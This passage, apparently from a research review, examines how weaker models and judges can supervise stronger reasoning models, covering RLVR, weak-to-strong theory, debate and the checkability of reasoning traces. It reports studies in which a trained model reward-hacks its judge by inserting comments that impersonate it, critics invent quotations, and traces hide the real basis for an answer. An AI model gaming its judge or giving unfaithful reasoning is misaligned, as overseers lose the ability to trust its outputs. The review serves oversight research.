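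RLVR disturbs a model much less than supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two copies of the same model on the same maths dataset, one by fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning. They then described the original and both copies using a shared list of features. Most features were common to the original and the trained copies, but fine-tuning quickly added many specialised ones, while reinforcement learning made smaller, more gradual changes. The two methods also had very different effects on other subjects. On a test of common sense, Qwen2.5 7B scored 77.6 percent before training, 76.1 percent after reinforcement learning and 30.1 percent after fine-tuning.

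Shi and colleagues also found a small set of features that helped on many tasks. Switching them off made the model trained with reinforcement learning worse, and strengthening them made the original model better. These results favour the view that RLVR brings out abilities the original model already has, but they don't settle the dispute, because a model could combine existing features in new ways.

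### Does the answer depend on size?

Most of these experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the effect of RLVR may differ in larger models. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) took OLMo 2, a family of open models, and compared versions that had supervised fine-tuning with versions that also had RLVR. The table shows their scores on grade-school maths problems that were not in the training data.

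| Size | Fine-tuned, pass@1 | RLVR, pass@1 | Fine-tuned, pass@8 | RLVR, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 17.8% | 74.3% | 69.1% | 94.3% |
| 13B | 64.9% | 81.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| 32B | 75.6% | 87.6% | 96.3% | 96.5% |

RLVR's advantage on a single attempt shrank from 56 points at 7B to 12 points at 32B, and RLVR made almost no difference to the larger models when they had eight attempts. Ye and colleagues infer that RLVR builds real reasoning ability in small models but mostly reduces the number of attempts large models need.

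The second half of this inference has better support than the first. The fine-tuned 7B model's score was still climbing steeply at eight attempts, so it might have caught up with a hundred attempts. For the larger models, the test was nearly too easy to show any difference. The RLVR versions had also been trained on preferences between answers, which could explain part of their lead.

In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models for probabilities in networks of causes and effects. RLVR beat fine-tuning on two of the three kinds of question for models of 7B and above, but not at 3B. Before training, the 3B model tried to work through the calculations but rarely succeeded, and RLVR taught it to skip them and state an answer. The fine-tuned models in this study never wrote out any reasoning, so the comparison favours RLVR more than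 Ye and colleagues' did.

The two trends are consistent if RLVR mainly makes existing skills more reliable. RLVR would then help little when a model has almost no skill at a task or is already reliable at it. The largest gains should come at model sizes between these extremes, and which sizes those are depends on how hard the task is.

### What each view predicts for weak supervision

If RLVR mostly makes existing abilities reliable, a student that has not yet had it should need only enough guidance to favour its good attempts over its bad ones. This would explain why Yuan and colleagues' small teachers recovered so much of what RLVR with true answers achieved. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how little the guidance has to contain. After Qwen3 14B was fine-tuned on reasoning traces from the Countdown game, its score on the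 2024 AIME rose from 14.7 to 41.7 percent. Countdown involves only simple arithmetic, so the model could hardly have learned contest maths from the traces. It may have learned to check its work and go back when an approach failed.

The same traces raised the score of InternLM2.5 20B, a larger but less capable model, only from 1.7 to 2.3 percent. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models tended to copy the length of the traces without learning the habits that made them useful. A supervisor's guidance can therefore be adequate for one student and nearly worthless for another, and it is not possible to tell which from their parameter counts.

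If RLVR mostly elicits abilities a model already has, then the model from before that training, acting as supervisor, could reach most of the reasoner's solutions by itself with enough attempts. More time would close much of the gap, so the reasoning gap would be quantitative by the remedy criterion even though a new kind of training produced it. But reaching a correct answer once in 256 attempts is much less useful to a supervisor that cannot tell which attempt is correct. A small model supervising a larger one may be worse off, because it can lack facts or concepts that no number of attempts would supply.

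If RLVR creates abilities, weak supervision faces a harder problem. A student with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in eight attempts about a third of the time, and training with a roughly accurate reward can build on those successes. If the chance is one in 10,000, fewer than one in 1,000 sets of eight attempts will include a success, so rewards have almost nothing to strengthen, whoever gives them. The student would need demonstrations, like those in Cai and colleagues' experiment. A weak supervisor could not write them, and it could not find the reasoner's solutions by trying again. If the new ability combines old skills, as in Countdown, the supervisor might still be able to check each part of a solution it would never have found.

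The experiments so far support the view that short training runs on problems of moderate difficulty elicit abilities a model already has. They do not show what much longer runs do to much larger models, which is the case that matters for oversight. The leading developers' reasoning models fall into this category, and outside researchers cannot compare them with the same models before this training.

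### Mistakes that the student cannot copy

A student may have all the ability it needs and still learn its teacher's errors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simple limit on how much of the teacher's error survives:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

The last term, called the misfit, measures how far the student's answers remain from the teacher's labels after training. The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit, so a larger misfit gives a lower upper limit on the student's error. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

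Suppose two essays both deserve a mark of 5, but the teacher gives them 8 and 4. The student can tell that the essays are equally good, so it can only give them the same mark, and the single mark closest to the teacher's two is 6. All the errors in the theorem are average squared differences, so the teacher's error is (3² + 1²)/2 = 5, the misfit between student and teacher is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4, and the student's error is 1² = 1. The student still marks too high, as the teacher did on average, but it has dropped the teacher's mistake of treating the essays differently because it could not represent that mistake.

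The theorem depends on several assumptions.

- The model predicts a number, and squared differences measure its error.
- Any blend of two functions that the student could learn is also a function it could learn. This holds when training adjusts only the last layer of the model, as developers sometimes do.
- One of those functions gives the true answers.
- Training finds the function that comes closest to the teacher's labels, given unlimited data.

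A second theorem relaxes the last two assumptions and adds error terms, which shrink as the student's best possible function gets closer to the truth and as the number of labels grows.

The first assumption is easy to overlook because 0.30 and 0.12 look like error rates. If a teacher gets 30 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong and the student disagrees with it on 12 percent, the theorem does not imply that the student gets at most 18 percent wrong, because each disagreement either corrects a mistake or introduces one. The student's error rate could be anywhere from 18 percent, if every disagreement is a correction, to 42 percent, if none is. If three quarters are corrections, it is 30 − 9 + 3 = 24 percent.

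*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification, with errors expressed in terms of probabilities. Its guarantee requires an unusual form of training. Standard training heavily penalises a student for giving a low probability to an answer that the teacher favours. The training in the paper measures the mismatch in the opposite direction and blends many final layers, for example 100. Burns and colleagues trained their students in the standard way, so this theorem does not cover them.

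### Differences in representation

A theorem about misfit does not explain why a student would fail to copy its teacher's mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions under which this happens. If most of the examples that the teacher mislabels closely resemble examples that it labels correctly, a student that treats similar examples alike cannot fit both, and will tend to follow the correct majority. Lang and colleagues call this pseudolabel correction. They use "coverage expansion" for a related effect, in which the student learns to label examples that the teacher could not label at all.

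What counts as similar depends on the student's representation, the internal description that a model forms of its input. Charikar and colleagues attribute the whole difference between weak and strong models to their representations. In one of their experiments with little data, a simpler model formed the better representation, so it counted as the strong model. Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, attribute the gain to the difference between the teacher's and student's representations. They study errors caused by the teacher's limited training data. In their analysis, the student inherits these errors along the dimensions that both representations share. Along dimensions that only the teacher uses, the errors act like random noise and mostly average out as the student sees more labels.

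These theories seem to favour scale gaps. A larger model forms its own representations during its own pretraining. A reasoning model and its original version share their pretraining, and the results of Du, Shi and their colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning leaves most of their features unchanged. In the extreme case, the two representations are identical and training adjusts only the last layer. The student can then copy the teacher exactly, so both the misfit and the guaranteed improvement are zero.

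The theorems that predict a small gain treat a model as a fixed rule that turns a question into an answer. A reasoning model writes a trace before it answers, and each line changes what it considers next. Two models with the same features could reach different answers because one checked its work. The prediction is most plausible when experimenters train a reasoning model to answer at once, as models do in Burns and colleagues' yes-or-no tasks, and least plausible when they let it reason first.

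### How alike are models' mistakes?

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because they are both usually right, so raw agreement says little about their mistakes. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with these accuracies would agree if their mistakes were independent. If each model answers 80 percent of four-option questions correctly, both would be right on 64 percent and both wrong on 4 percent. They would pick the same wrong option on a third of that 4 percent, or 1.3 percent of all questions. Expected agreement is therefore 65.3 percent. If the models actually agree on 80 percent, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 would mean they agree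 no more than chance predicts. The full version of the measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

Goel and colleagues report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also report that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. In experiments like those of Burns and colleagues, they found that strong students gained more from weak supervisors whose mistakes were less like the students' own. They attribute part of this effect to complementary knowledge, meaning things the weak supervisor knows and the strong student does not. An explanation based only on eliciting what the student already knows would leave out this contribution from the supervisor.

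The measure adjusts for each model's accuracy but not for the difficulty of each question. Some questions are misleading and lead different models to the same wrong answer. As models improve, these questions may make up a larger share of their remaining mistakes. The models' mistakes could then become more alike even if their ways of thinking do not.

### Does reasoning training make mistakes more alike?

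No one appears to have measured whether two models' mistakes are more alike when the gap between them comes from reasoning training or when it comes from scale. Goel and colleagues related similarity to capability, but did not distinguish capability gained through size from capability gained through reasoning training.

Yue and colleagues list the problems each model solved, which gives a partial view of a reasoning gap. On the 2024 AIME, the original 7B model never solved seven of the 30 problems. The version trained with RLVR never solved 11, including the same seven. If failures were independent, we would expect only two or three of the seven to be among those 11. But the hardest problems defeat most models, so a larger ordinary model might have failed on many of the seven too. The lists also don't show whether the two models gave the same wrong answers, which is what matters when one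 model labels data for the other.

Shared pretraining is a reason to expect the supervisor and the student to make similar mistakes. A model that has learned something false will probably still repeat it after RLVR on maths problems, and longer reasoning may only produce a more elaborate defence of the error. Reinforcement learning could also make an occasional mistake frequent. Suppose the supervisor and the student each give the same wrong answer to a question 40 percent of the time. If their attempts are independent, both give that answer 16 percent of the time. If training makes the student's answers more consistent, so that it gives the wrong one 90 percent of the time, the overlap rises to 36 percent.

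Other mistakes should become less alike. A reasoning model that checks its arithmetic will correct slips that its original version still makes, so the two may share few errors on long calculations. A larger model without reasoning training may know many more facts but still make careless slips of its own. Scale could therefore make two models' mistakes differ more than reasoning training does on factual questions, but less on calculations.

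This would be fairly easy to test, because it requires only the models' answers. Researchers could take a small model, a reasoning model made by training that small model with RLVR, and a larger ordinary model, then compute the small model's similarity to each of the other two, separately for facts and calculations. The larger model must match the reasoning model's accuracy on each set of questions, because similarity rises with capability. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with the reasoning model answering immediately, without a reasoning trace, to separate the effect of the trace from that of lasting changes to the model.

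## Can a weaker judge tell when a stronger reasoner is wrong?

A model trained on thousands of weak labels can avoid reproducing some of its teacher's mistakes, but a judge decides on one answer at a time, and any wrong answer it approves gets through.

Two rates describe a judge's skill: the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Judges tend to accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, about 60 to 65 percent of the best three judges' errors were false acceptances. If developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards in training, each false acceptance reinforces a wrong answer from the stronger model.

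### Fifteen solvers and fifteen judges

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had each of 15 models judge solutions written by all 15. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The 4,444 problems covered maths, academic knowledge and reasoning about short texts. The judge received a problem and one solution, wrote out its reasoning, and labelled the solution correct or incorrect.

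Most judges reliably accepted right answers from any solver, but their ability to reject wrong answers depended heavily on which solver wrote them. When judging maths, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3 32B.

Suppose a solver is right 60 percent of the time and the judge accepts 95 percent of its right solutions. If the judge's false acceptance rate is 32 percent, 82 percent of the solutions it accepts are right. If the rate is 83 percent, only 63 percent are right, which is barely better than the 60 percent without a judge.

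Zhou and colleagues compared the solvers on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so harder problems cannot explain the difference. They suspected that weak solvers' mistakes are more obvious, so they had another model search 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, slips in basic maths and missing final answers. Stronger solvers' wrong solutions contained fewer of these errors. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues read closely, a strong solver would overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer, which a judge would miss if it only checked whether each line follows from the one before.

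Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. This biased them against correct answers to hard problems. GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own working in 39 percent of the cases where it wrongly rejected a solution to a hard problem.

### Did size or training make the errors harder to catch?

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B differ in size, developer and training, so the fall from 68 to 17 percent does not show which difference mattered. The judge, Qwen2.5 72B, was more than twice as large as Qwen3 32B, the solver whose errors it missed most often. But Qwen3 32B was better at maths, solving about 60 percent of one group of hard problems, compared with about 40 percent for the judge.

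Most of the model families include several sizes, so the results can be roughly split by size. Gemma 2 27B beat Gemma 2 9B by 10.3 points on 181 moderately easy maths problems. After GPT-4o judged both models' solutions and discarded those it thought wrong, the lead fell to 2.5 points. The smaller model gained more partly because it had more mistakes to remove, and partly because GPT-4o rejected a larger share of the mistakes made by weaker solvers.

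The solvers cannot be split by reasoning training in a similar way. Qwen3 models can reason at length, but Zhou and colleagues switched that mode off when the models wrote solutions. They tested two Qwen3 models as judges with the mode on, and these also caught fewer of the stronger solvers' errors, although their rejection rates did not appear to fall as far.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, held size fixed and followed two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters through successive stages of training. At each stage they tested whether the explanation accompanying an answer helped other models judge it. They sorted the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the judge could already tell without the explanation. They then averaged the judge's accuracy across the four groups, so a judge that approved every answer would score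 only 50 percent.

Training raised the models' own accuracy on grade-school maths by up to 56 points, but the measure of checkability barely changed. Some of the training made errors harder to spot. When one model's wrong answer had fooled the judges without an explanation, adding the explanation led them to the right verdict 71.7 percent of the time before the model was trained on preferences between answers, and 60.2 percent afterwards. This preference training did not enlarge the model or reward it for correct final answers. Zhu and colleagues think it made all the explanations more fluent, including the bad ones. Supervision across a gap can therefore become harder for a reason that has little to do with size or reasoning.

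Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, come closer to separating the effects of size from those of reasoning training, though mainly in the judge. They tested 37 models, among them Qwen models before and after the developers' post-training, which included reinforcement learning for reasoning. Larger judges were more accurate overall and rejected fewer right answers, but they did not consistently accept fewer wrong ones. Post-training made judges more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but better at judging models from other families.

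Lu and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong solutions when the solver's writing resembled their own, which fits the earlier concern about models that make similar mistakes. Reasoning training may also leave a model with little to gain from judging its own solutions, because it already checks its work while solving. Qwen3 models did this in 96 percent of their solutions, compared with 1 to 2 percent for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

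This experiment includes the pairs that would be most useful here: a model from before reasoning training judging the version trained to reason. But Lu and colleagues count the two versions as separate families, so their averages mix these pairs with judgements of unrelated models. Reporting the pairs separately would show, without new experiments, how well judges do when the stronger model differs from them almost only in reasoning.

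### What written reasoning adds to a judge

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested the same judge with and without written reasoning. On JudgeBench, where the judge picks the correct answer from a pair, Qwen3.5 4B scored 65.6 percent when it gave only a verdict and 84.0 percent when it could reason first. GPT-5.6, a leading commercial model, scored 84.4 percent with its reasoning switched off.

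| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar (following instructions) | RewardBench 2 (best of four answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, verdict only | 65.6% | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B with reasoning | 84.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6, verdict only | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% |

The judges in the middle two rows have similar scores, but one relies on written reasoning and the other, presumably much larger, does not. Nobody has yet compared which errors the two miss, or how well each evaluates the same strong solver.

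Subramanian concludes that the small judge's weakness at checking correctness comes from a lack of reasoning rather than from its size. The first two rows support the view that reasoning matters, but GPT-5.6 still scored 9 points higher on JudgeBench when both models could reason. Reasoning also made the small model slow, with a median of 117 seconds per verdict, and it often reached its output limit and had to be forced to answer.

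Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with the judge's ability to solve them, but on the hardest problems it levelled off early.

A judge can also use a stronger model's reasoning. Subramanian tested a 4B judge that always answers immediately, and its JudgeBench score rose from 66.6 to 88.0 percent when it could compare each answer with one written by GPT-5.6. This works only if the stronger model is trustworthy. Debate is an attempt to get similar help from models that may not be trustworthy.

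### Debate before reasoning models

Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself as judges. Whether debate helped depended on the task and the judge.

| Task | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Only the debaters could read an article | Better for most judges | Better, except for Gemma 7B |
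| Everyone had the same text | Better | Better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Everyone had the same text and images | Better | No clear difference |

Debate helped most clearly when the article was hidden from the judges, but they did better when they could read it themselves. On the other tasks, where the gap was in ability, debate helped a little or not at all. Gemma 7B may have been too weak a judge to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters.

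Consultancy was also easy to beat because the experimenters made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. In a fairer version, the strong model chose its own side. It chose correctly on 84 percent of the questions where everyone had the same text. Having an opponent argue back helped judges a lot when the model chose wrongly, but made them do slightly worse when it chose correctly.

Longer debates did not help, and asking judges to write out their reasoning either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspected that weak judges were relying on their own poor reasoning instead of the debaters' better arguments. Subramanian's small judge did much better when it wrote out its reasoning, but its developers had trained it to reason, and the 2024 judges predate that kind of training. Whether written reasoning helps a judge therefore seems to depend on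 whether the judge has learned to reason well.

### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested newer models on harder tasks without hiding anything from the judge. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to work out a rule from example grids and apply it exactly.

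In their form of debate, a strong model proposes a solution and argues for it. A second copy of the model acts as critic and decides whether to agree. The judge decides whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer makes its case without a critic. Neither model has to defend a position it believes is false, so consultancy is a harder baseline for debate to beat than it was in 2024.

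Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For each verdict, correct or incorrect, they calculated

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge gets one F1 score for identifying correct solutions and another for identifying incorrect ones. Each score combines precision, the share of the relevant verdicts that are right, and recall, the share of the relevant solutions that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 74 percent of solutions are correct and a judge approves everything, its accuracy is 74 percent, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.43 because its F1 is 0.85 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones.

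The table gives the results for all five pairs. The last column shows how often judges did their own checking when they reached a correct verdict, based on transcript reviews.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checks: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
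| gpt-oss 120B and gpt-oss 20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

Debate clearly helped three pairs. For the other two, the experiment rules out a benefit of more than about 3 to 5 points. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain this difference. The larger Qwen3.5 pair and the gpt-oss pair have almost the same gap, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but debate helped one ten times as much as the other.

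Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when two conditions held: the critic was better at classifying solutions than the unaided judge, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked less once a critic was present, and tended to summarise its opinion as if it were a witness's testimony.

Where debate worked, it did so mainly by reducing how often judges approved wrong solutions. That rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected about as many right solutions as before. A critic could point to an input that would break a program, or to a grid that didn't fit the proposed rule. Judges that heard such a critic scored within 3 points of the critic.

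Whether a pair gained depended on the critic's lead over its judge. The strong models solved 60 to 74 percent of problems but classified 76 to 91 percent of solutions correctly. They were better at checking than at solving even in the pairs that gained nothing, so that advantage alone was not enough.

The critic's opening statement provided nearly all of the benefit. Adding rebuttals left 94 to 99 percent of verdicts unchanged in the pairs that gained from debate. Giving the judge a second consultant, who solved the problem independently and argued for that solution, made no clear difference to the larger Qwen3.5 pair and lowered the smaller Qwen pair's score by 5.6 points.

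### Changing only the judge

Elasky and colleagues reran the judging for the larger Qwen3.5 pair on the same solutions and arguments. They replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model and, separately, gave the judges a simpler prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own check. Scores are macro-F1 in percent.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
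|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original prompt | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

The larger judge did much better alone, so it had less to gain from the critic. Its score with debate hardly changed. This is the study's cleanest evidence about scale because the solutions, arguments and model family stayed the same.

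The simpler prompt had a similar effect without changing either model. The 35B judge had been producing faulty counterexamples to correct solutions, and the original instructions seem to have encouraged this. Half of the apparent benefit of debate in this pair came from a prompt that made the judge less accurate without debate, so Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate.

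The same change lowered gpt-oss 20B's scores by 2 to 7 points, partly because the model more often failed to give its verdict in a readable format. How weak a judge appears in a test can thus depend on how well the instructions suit that model.

### Bigger models and newer versions

Two of the five pairs consist of a large and a small model from the same generation, and debate raised their judges' scores by 14.0 and 1.4 points. In two others, the strong model is a newer version, and the gains were 14.0 and 15.7 points. The remaining pair, Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B, differs in both size and generation. These results suggest, but do not establish, that debate works better when the gap comes from newer training than when it comes from size.

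The results don't support that conclusion, because both pairs from the same generation worked on code, while both pairs with a newer version worked on puzzles. The puzzle judges had far more room to benefit from help, since alone they could solve only 12.5 and 28.8 percent of the puzzles, whereas the code judges could solve more than half of their problems. A wrong grid may also be easier to demonstrate than a bug in a program. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 120 puzzles. The gain for the Opus pair could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 26 points.

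Comparing an older model with a newer version does not isolate a difference in reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash differ in product tier as well as version, and Anthropic has not published everything it changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. All nine models in the five pairs can reason at length, so no pair compares a model that has reasoning training with one that doesn't.

Running both kinds of pair on both tasks would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the models. If the gpt-oss judge also gained 14 points on puzzles, the task would look like the main cause. If it still gained nothing while the Opus judge gained on code, the models would be the more likely explanation, though we still couldn't separate the effect of size from that of training.

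### Weakening a judge without shrinking it

In the experiments described so far, the strong model does not learn from the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used the verdicts as training rewards. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the human raters. The risk is reward hacking, which here means that the model being trained learns to win the judge's approval without solving the problem.

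One experiment trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the same model was also trained as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Neither version used the true answers in training. A third version, trained on the true answers by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), served as the upper bound.

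The baseline model soon learned to hack the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of the model's solutions contained such comments. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
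|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers (RLVR) | 77.3% |

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that debate recovered 45 percent of the performance gap, measured from the baseline's peak to the ceiling. PGR as defined earlier starts instead from the weak supervisor's own score of 66.7 percent. By that measure, the baseline briefly reached a PGR of 56 percent and debate reached 76 percent. Debate's more important advantage is that its accuracy lasted, because a developer without true answers would not know when to stop training to catch the baseline at its peak.

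They then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Its parameters did not change, so the experiment separates the effect of limited reasoning from that of model size. It does not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the judge still had that training but could not make full use of it.

Reward hacking set in faster with this judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critic helped more. With that extra turn, the model reached nearly the same accuracy as it had with the normal judge and one critique. Even then, this judge's verdicts still started out less reliable than the normal judge's, and they worsened at about the same rate.

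The normal judge gained nothing from the extra turn, which matches what Elasky and colleagues found about rebuttals. The weakened judge may have needed it because the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. A reply gave the solver a chance to point out these false claims. The solver's replies were also poorly argued, since it learned to use capital letters and accusations.

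These results depend on keeping critiques short. In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly.

A next experiment could replace the judge with a smaller model that can still reason and has the same starting accuracy. If an extra turn helped both judges equally, the source of the handicap would matter little. If the smaller judge gained less, it may lack knowledge that a rebuttal of that length can't supply.

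### Which measurement predicts good judging?

Parameter counts are a poor guide across model families. A 72B judge missed most of a 32B solver's errors, and gpt-oss 20B gained almost nothing from a critic six times its size. Size is more informative within a family, where the larger Qwen3.5 judge was clearly better than the smaller one. A general capability rating, like the one Engels and colleagues used for their oversight games, would also fail to capture differences between tasks.

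Written reasoning can greatly improve a judge, as it did for Qwen3.5 4B. But we can't tell whether a judge will catch a particular solver's errors just from knowing that it can reason. All five judges that Elasky and colleagues tested could reason, yet two of them did not benefit from debate.

The best predictor so far is the critic's lead over the judge on the task itself, provided that the judge checks the critic's claims. A simple calculation shows why both parts matter. Suppose a judge adopts the critic's verdict in a random share a of cases and otherwise trusts its own. Then

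judge's accuracy with a critic = accuracy alone + a × (critic's accuracy − judge's accuracy alone)

If the critic is right 85 percent of the time and the judge 67 percent, a judge that always follows the critic gains 18 percentage points, and one that follows it a third of the time gains 6. If the critic is no better than the judge, there is no gain, however often the judge follows it. The judge will do better than these estimates if it can tell good criticisms from bad ones, and worse if it falls for bluffs.

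The formula also shows that the finding is partly arithmetic, because a judge that copies a better classifier is bound to improve. The evidence that real judges follow this pattern comes from only five pairs. In each pair, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the evidence cannot show how much each matters separately. Measuring the lead requires known answers, so developers would have to measure it on tasks they can check and hope that it carries over to the others.

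Training can also change a critic's lead over the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a critic using the true answers, and it learned to recognise wrong solutions quite well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. A critic can therefore be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions without being able to convince the judge.

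## Does visible reasoning make up for the gap?

A larger model does more computation per token, in numerical activity that a supervisor cannot read. After RLVR, a model does about as much computation per token as before, and much of its advantage comes from writing out more reasoning and building on it. A supervisor that can read this reasoning may therefore be able to check a solution it could not have found.

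Korbak and colleagues explain why a model has to write out some of its work on hard enough tasks. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process each fragment of text through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only upwards through the stack, so a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes something down and reads it back. Suppose a model has 60 layers and a task takes 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before. Even if every layer completed a step, the model could do only 60 before it had to write. On easier tasks the model could manage without written reasoning, and any it does produce reflects a tendency that training could change.

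Weak monitors can benefit from visible reasoning. Baker and colleagues (2025) had a less capable model read the traces of a reasoning model, and Korbak and colleagues cite this work as evidence that weak monitors with access to reasoning could catch misbehaviour more effectively than monitors that see only actions. When a model exploits a flaw in its training task, its reasoning often includes an explicit phrase such as "Let's hack". A monitor can recognise such a phrase without being able to do the task. Honest mistakes aren't flagged in this way, so a supervisor has to follow the reasoning to catch them.

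### Three ways a trace can fail

A trace may be illegible or incomplete, the two failures that Emmons and colleagues measure with their scores for legibility and coverage.

The third failure is harder to notice because the text can look perfect. A model might take its answer from a hint in the question and then write a derivation that leads there. If the derivation is sound, a supervisor can still use it to check whether the answer is right, but it gives a false account of why the model chose that answer. One test is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes.

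Emmons and colleagues found that several leading models of 2025 had high monitorability on the first two failures. But a capable language model did the scoring, so the result does not show that a much weaker reader could have followed the same traces.

### Correct answers that people struggle to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that training can make a model's visible reasoning harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct final answers to grade-school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible.

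Human contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. They could reliably tell right from wrong before the model's training, but were slower and less accurate after it. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that their errors nearly doubled. The decline was largest on questions the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

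This is one of the few experiments in which people supervised a model before and after training for correctness, with its size held fixed. The 45-second time limit makes the result hard to interpret, because anyone will judge a long solution less accurately than a short one in that time. The contractors might regain some of the lost accuracy if they had ten minutes.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried to train a model whose solutions are easy to check. They used a small model as the verifier and a large one as the prover, and repeated two steps.

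1. Train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. Train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

Each round adds the latest misleading solutions to the verifier's training, so the same trick stops working. By the end, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as they could judge the original model's. But the helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as that of the model trained for correctness alone, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

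The prover and verifier differed in scale, and the method worked only when the gap was moderate.

| Verifier's pretraining compute, relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Unstable training, weak provers, poor legibility |
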